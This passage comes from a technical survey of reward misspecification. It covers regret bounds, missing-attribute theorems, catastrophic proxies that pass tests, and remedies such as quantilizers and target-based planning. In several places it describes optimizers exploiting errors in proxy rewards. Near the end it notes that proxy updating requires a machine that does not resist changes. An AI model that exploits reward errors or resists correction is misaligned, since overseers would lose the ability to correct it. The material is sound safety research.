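A more demanding approach keeps every reward that fits the data and chooses an option that is good under all of them. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when this works. In the paper's model, each answer is either good or bad, the labels are correct, and the true reward belongs to a known class. For each new prompt, an existing language model generates k answers, and the learner must pick a good one. If each answer is good with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) ln(1/ε) answers are enough to include a good one with probability 1 − ε. For example, 24 answers are enough when γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01.

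The learner discards every reward that contradicts the training labels or rejects all k answers. It then takes the minimum over the remaining rewards, so an answer counts as good only if all of them accept it.

This works when the rewards agree on the order of the answers. Suppose the answers run from 1, the most cautious, to 5, the boldest, and each reward accepts every answer up to some limit. The limit can differ from prompt to prompt, so training does not reveal it for a new prompt. If the sampled answers are 2 and 4, every remaining reward accepts at least one of them, so its limit is at least 2 and it accepts answer 2. A learner that chose a single reward in advance could do worse. If that reward had a limit of 4, it would accept both answers, and the learner might return 4 when the true limit was 3.

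The minimum fails when no answer is acceptable under all the remaining rewards. Suppose there are two possible answers, a and b. For every prompt except one, a is good and b may be bad; for the exception, the roles are reversed. If the learner has not found the exception and meets a new prompt, only a is acceptable under some of the remaining rewards and only b under others, so neither is acceptable under the minimum.

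Choosing *a* would still be a good policy. It can be wrong only for the exceptional prompt, which would probably have appeared in training if it were common. Hanneke and colleagues give a general method for such cases. The learner is trained to compare answers in pairs, runs a tournament among the *k* answers, and returns the one with the most wins. If there are *B* bad answers and the learner correctly compares each of them with every good answer, each good answer wins at least *B* times and each bad one at most *B* − 1 times.

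They prove that a class of rewards is learnable in this sense exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which, whichever answer in each pair is labelled good, some reward in the class accepts all the good answers and rejects the others. It is 0 in the example with limits, because no reward accepts a bolder answer while rejecting a more cautious one, and 1 in the example with an exceptional prompt. The tournament is usually right, but some remaining rewards may reject the answer it chooses.

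Both methods depend on correct labels. If the labellers accept a persuasive but wrong answer during training, the learner discards the true reward, because it contradicts that label. The remaining rewards may all accept similar answers later.

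## When the true reward lies outside every weighting

A missing motive, or one that measures the wrong thing, can leave an error in the reward under every weighting. Covers and certificates do not help with that error, but if it is small at every step, the total loss it causes has a simple bound.

### The cost of a small remainder

Let w be the allowed weighting that comes closest to the true reward r*. At each step, the true reward is the weighted sum of the motives plus a remainder e:

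r*(s, a) = w · r(s, a) + e(s, a).

Suppose the remainder never exceeds η in either direction. Over a whole plan, the discounted remainders add up to at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ), so a plan's true value is within this distance of its score w · V. Now suppose a certificate proves that a plan's regret is at most ρ under every allowed weighting. In the worst case, the remainder lowers this plan's true value by η/(1 − γ) and raises the best alternative's by the same amount. Therefore

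true regret ≤ ρ + 2η/(1 − γ).

With η = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the extra loss can reach 2 × 0.05/0.01 = 10. If the weighted reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, scores range from 0 to 100, so a loss of 10 is a tenth of the range.

The loss can be this large. Suppose two 100-step routes both earn 0.5 per step on every motive, but the true reward per step is 0.45 on the first route and 0.55 on the second. Both routes score 50 under any weighting, so a certificate correctly shows zero regret for either. A planner that takes the first route gets a true value of 45 instead of 55.

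Adding weightings can reduce ρ, even to zero, but it never reduces η, because η is the distance from the true reward to the nearest allowed weighting, whether or not the planner has tried that weighting. In the example, the two routes would stay tied even with a million weightings. Widening the allowed range can reduce η if the designers had drawn it too narrowly. Otherwise, they need another motive or a better measurement.

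The bound is looser than necessary for plans that behave alike. The remainder affects a comparison between two plans only where their visit frequencies differ, so the hidden loss is at most η times the total difference in those frequencies. With γ = 0.99, a plan's discounted visits add up to 100. If a new plan differs from a trusted plan in where 10 of those visits go, the total difference is 20 (10 visits lost in some places and 10 gained in others). With η = 0.05, the hidden loss is then at most 0.05 × 20 = 1.

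Designers also have to know η, which depends on what they left out. Testing the motives on a sample of states shows how often the error is large, but η is the largest error in any state. A reward that is accurate in all but one state in a million could still be 1 instead of 0 in that state. A planner that can stay there forever would overestimate its plan's value by as much as 100.

### When a whole motive is missing

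A missing motive can cause an unlimited loss if it competes for resources with the motives on the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model where a state consists of several attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but a resource constraint limits the possible combinations. A machine optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

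If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could still give up a little of it to get more of something the proxy counts.

This need not be harmful. Their main theorem gives a condition under which it is, which is that for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general.

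For example, suppose two attributes share a budget of 10, and utility is twice the first plus the second. Moving a unit from the second to the first always raises utility by 1, so a machine optimizing a proxy that counts only the first attribute keeps raising utility, however far it goes. The condition fails here because utility stays high as the first attribute grows without limit. When the condition does hold, it is usually because of diminishing returns.

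Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. People's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the system maximises revenue plus engagement, keeping those two equal to each other and the other two equal to each other. Utility starts at 16 and rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so a short trial would look like a success. Utility then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero.

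The theorem covers only proxies that leave something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives test scores as a proxy for education and step counts as a proxy for health. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth found the theorem insightful but objected to this restriction, because a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be simpler than what people value.

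### Proxies that pass a test

Cross and colleagues respond with three models, one of which describes such proxies. In each, researchers test an agent's value function against the human one and deploy the agent if it passes. The agent then optimises with increasing power, which concentrates probability on the states it values most. Cross and colleagues call a value function catastrophic if this optimisation drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation. They call it partly catastrophic if expected human value ends at or below some chosen level that is less than the maximum.

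The first model has finitely many states, each with a value between 0 and 1. The test limits the share of states that the agent and the human value differently. In one example, an agent sets two railway switches, and the two trains crash if both turn.

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
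| Both turn (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one state in four, so it passes any test that allows an error rate of 25%. Suppose it chooses each state with a probability proportional to exp(k × the agent's value for that state), where k is its optimising power. At k = 0 it chooses at random, with a 25% chance of a crash. That chance rises to 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50.

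If human values vary but no state has a human value of exactly 1, a catastrophic function can pass whenever the test allows even one wrong state. With 20 switches, the test would have to rule out even a single error among more than a million settings to exclude such functions. If m states do have a human value of 1, and human values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic function needs at least m + 1 errors, because it must undervalue all m of those states and overvalue the worst state. With fewer errors, an agent may still choose the crash, but some methods of optimisation would lead it to a good state instead.

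The second model has a continuous range of states, and both value functions are continuous and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The test requires that, for states drawn from some probability density, the two functions rarely differ by more than a set tolerance. Some catastrophic function always passes, however small the tolerance and the permitted failure rate. The proof takes the human value function and adds a spike at the worst state, narrow enough for the test to miss nearly always. (It also adds a dip elsewhere and trims the extremes, to keep the function within the rules.)

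The third model is an answer to Neth's objection. The agent's value rises with every attribute that people care about, but the agent may trade the attributes off differently than people do. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, some proxy of this kind reduces human value to a given level or lower if and only if some Pareto-optimal combination has a human value that low. For instance, a restaurant agent may value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The outcome is the worst possible for people only if the range of combinations has an unusual shape, because no other combination can be better or worse than the chosen one on every attribute.

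These theorems prove that bad proxies exist, which is much weaker than showing that training would produce them. Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked function is unnatural, and they leave open how likely a catastrophic function is. In the planning experiments with learned rewards, search found and exploited errors that the tests missed, but those errors were broader than a single spike.

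### How much the designers would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe reward function must contain. They consider rewards that depend only on the outcome, and not on how the agent brings it about. They define catastrophe by comparing performance with two reference points:

- **Contemporary value** is the best expected performance of a plan chosen without information about the environment or the designers' wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does neither good nor harm.
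- **Primordial value** is the best expected performance of a highly capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what the designers want. Such an agent might rearrange the world in ways that suit nobody.

Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. This threshold distinguishes harmful plans from imperfect ones. Regret does not, because a plan with a regret of 10 may still be much better than using no agent.

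Let q be the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and T the threshold. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. The factor in square brackets grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because most safe outcomes are unattainable in any particular environment, so the designers must in effect supply a long list of alternatives.

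With T = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the expression in square brackets comes to 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If p is one in a trillion, it needs at least 290 gigabytes or so. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem is better evidence of what the requirement depends on than of how large it is.

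The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would not help predict whether the next one is. A second version allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes and none between groups. It replaces p with the attainability of a group, which may be much higher. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would not be much higher if events are deterministic and similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far human preferences generalise. Marklund and colleagues also point out that today's systems usually stop training early and run with fixed parameters, so these systems do not explicitly maximise a reward once deployed.

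Limiting the agent's capability can make the same harmful proxy useful. In another theorem, the agent balances a higher proxy reward against staying close to a set of harmless starting plans. Some proxy and some degree of optimisation then beat the contemporary value, however few bits the designers can supply, as long as some of the starting plans can turn out better than others. The theorem does not specify that degree of optimisation. A slight shift towards plans with a higher proxy reward gains from the proxy's accurate parts without reaching the extreme plans that exploit its errors.

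*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) changes the reference points. The upper one is the value if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the value of a very simple sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a Minecraft city replaced by random blocks. In a grid-world example the two values are 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of the difference. A robot that breaks a vase also falls below the upper value, but only slightly. Designers can use the new definition to judge whether the extra loss of 10 in the remainder bound would be a setback or a disaster.

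### Does a set of candidates escape these results?

These theorems concern a single fixed proxy. The extension below to a planner with several candidates is inferred from the published proofs, and the papers do not state it.

The missing-motive theorem still holds if every candidate is a weighting of the same incomplete list of motives. Because the weights sum to one, raising every listed motive by the same small amount raises the score under every weighting by that amount, and so raises the worst-case value. The planner still gains by giving up some of the omitted attribute for a little more of everything on the list. The same is true for a planner that minimises the largest regret, provided the best scores are finite, because each regret is a fixed best score minus the plan's score. The argument doesn't depend on how many weightings the planner tests.

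When candidates omit different attributes, planning against all of them can limit the harm from each omission. In the recommendation example, suppose one candidate counts revenue and engagement, and the other counts diversity and well-being. Maximising either one alone gives a utility of 14.1. A planner that maximises the lower of the two scores sets all four attributes to 5, for a utility of 20. It reaches the exact optimum only because the example is symmetrical, but including both candidates keeps the planner from sacrificing the attributes that either one omits.

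In the railway example, a second candidate that gives the crash a value of 0 is enough to stop a worst-case planner from choosing the crash. But the tests in the first two models of Cross and colleagues are run on one value function at a time, so every member of a large set could pass with the same error. The existence results therefore also apply to sets. The probability of such a set depends on how much the candidates' errors overlap.

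The result about trade-offs does not hold if the true reward is one of the allowed weightings. Suppose the mining company's true weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Optimizing a proxy with these weights reversed would lead to B, which is worth 1 under the true weights. A planner that guards against every weighting chooses C, which is worth 6.

Whether the information theorem applies depends on whether the planner takes the lowest score before or after averaging over outcomes. If it first gives each complete outcome its lowest score under any candidate and then averages, those lowest scores form a single reward function, so the theorem applies and the whole list of candidates must carry the required information. Ten candidates built from the same data carry no more information about the designers' wishes than those data do. If the planner instead averages each candidate's scores and then takes the lowest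 average, it is not maximising one fixed reward, and the published proof does not cover it.

A planner can avoid the information requirement by not always optimising. A harmless starting plan achieves the contemporary value without any information about the true reward. The theorem assumes an agent that always maximises its proxy, so it does not apply to a planner that returns to the starting plan whenever it lacks evidence of an improvement.

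### Compromises that no weighting selects

The true preference may also lie outside every weighting even when no motive is missing. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has three time steps before it must recharge. It can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each.

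| Plan | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.6 | Smaller number of rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The balanced plan matches (3, 0) only if w is at most 1/3, and (0, 2) only if w is at least 1/2, so no weighting makes it the best plan, as with the (4, 4) mining site. Choosing (3, 0) with probability 0.4 and (0, 2) otherwise averages (1.2, 1.2), but each day one neighbourhood gets no rides. Designers who want balance every day, or who require deterministic plans for safety or accountability, therefore need the balanced plan. The remainder bound does not help, because a preference about a day's totals is not a small error in the reward at each step.

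Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, search for every Pareto-optimal vector, including those that linear weightings miss. Their method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, works by ruling out parts of the space of possible value vectors:

1. Maximise and minimise each motive separately to find a box that contains every Pareto-optimal vector.
2. Choose a corner of the region that remains, and ask a solver for a Pareto-optimal plan that beats this corner on every motive.
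3. If the solver finds one, remove everything worse than the new plan, and everything better on every motive, since nothing there can be achievable. If it finds none, remove everything that would beat the corner on every motive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no remaining vector can be further than a chosen tolerance from one already found.

For the taxi, step 1 finds (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the box runs from (0, 0) to (3, 2). Only the plan (1, 1) beats (0, 0) on both motives, so the first query finds it. The next two queries, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), find nothing, and the set is complete.

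At every stage, the upper corners of the remaining region bound the distance to any Pareto-optimal vector the method has not found. In the taxi example, this bound is 2 before the first query, 1 after it, and 0 at the end. With a positive tolerance, the method always stops. If every motive runs from 0 to 10 and the tolerance is 1, it needs at most 19 queries for two motives, 40,951 for five and 6.5 billion for ten. The guarantees assume a reliable solver, which a neural network may not be. Röpke and colleagues add a procedure that corrects earlier steps when a later result contradicts them, but some errors may never produce a contradiction.

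Peng and colleagues instead assume that the designers know their non-linear preference, and maximise its average value over individual journeys. The planner must therefore track the rewards so far and the time left. To keep these cases finite, the algorithm rounds the accumulated rewards down to a grid. It works backwards from the last step, and its plan is provably within any chosen error of the best, as long as small changes in the totals change the preference only slightly. The running time is exponential in the number of motives. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and a grid spacing of 1, there are about 10,000 combinations of totals for two motives and 10 billion for five.

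In tests with a simulated taxi and five groups of passengers, where the preference was the geometric mean of the groups' totals, the algorithm scored 2.31 and the best alternative scored 1.18. An equal linear weighting scored 0 because at least one group got no rides. But when there were two groups and the preference was the smaller total, the algorithm scored 3.0, while alternating between the best plan for each group scored 4.1. These tests used a coarser grid than the guarantee requires.

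Designers who don't know their non-linear preference can choose from the set that the first method finds, as long as that preference rises with every motive's average. Neither method helps with a motive that nobody listed.

### Searching less hard

The remaining remedies limit the damage from errors the planner can't detect. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the options and picks one at random from the top share q, instead of taking the best. Any option is at most 1/q times as likely to be picked as under an ordinary random choice, so the expected hidden harm is also at most 1/q times as large.

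Suppose people would ordinarily choose among 10,000 plans, one of which would cause a hidden loss of 1,000. A random choice has an expected hidden loss of 0.1. Picking at random from the top 1% raises this to at most 10, while a maximiser loses the full 1,000 if the harmful plan ranks first. The bound doesn't depend on how the plans are ranked, so the planner could rank them by worst-case value over many weightings and still have some protection against a motive missing from all of them.

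This protection usually requires the planner to give up the very best plans, and it works only if the ordinary choices are fairly safe to begin with. Designers should also apply the method to whole plans rather than to each step, because picking from the top 10% at each of ten successive steps can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it would ordinarily be.

### Aiming for an acceptable range

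*Non-Maximizing Policies That Fulfill Multi-Criterion Aspirations in Expectation* (2024) replaces maximisation with targets for the expected totals on several criteria. The mining company might ask for between 4 and 7 units of each mineral on average. Plan C and a coin toss between A and B both meet this target. The company can then choose between them on other grounds, such as which disturbs the surroundings less.

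A target removes the planner's incentive to push further, but the planner gives up the reward it could have earned above the target. In the recommendation example, if the system keeps the four attributes in equal pairs as before but stops when revenue and engagement each reach 4, diversity and well-being are still at 5.8, and utility is 19.7 instead of 14.1. However, a system that reached the same target wastefully, with diversity and well-being at zero, would have a utility of only 8, because the target does not protect the attributes it leaves out.

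### Adding and updating motives

Of these remedies, only adding the missing motive reduces the remainder. If a new motive lowers η from 0.05 to 0.01, the extra loss at γ = 0.99 falls from 10 to 2. But someone has to notice that the motive is missing and find a way to measure it, and a poor measurement gives the planner something new to exploit. Every extra motive also makes covers and sets of plans larger.

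Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider what designers can do if they can't include every attribute at once. If the machine keeps all the omitted attributes at their current levels, and the proxy matches human utility at those levels, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in human utility. This requires the machine to avoid changing many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

Designers can also change the proxy as the machine works. At each stage they include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra utility per unit of resource. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. This works if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, does not resist changes to its proxy, and reduces omitted attributes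 only to improve the included ones. If it may destroy resources for a negligible gain, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss.
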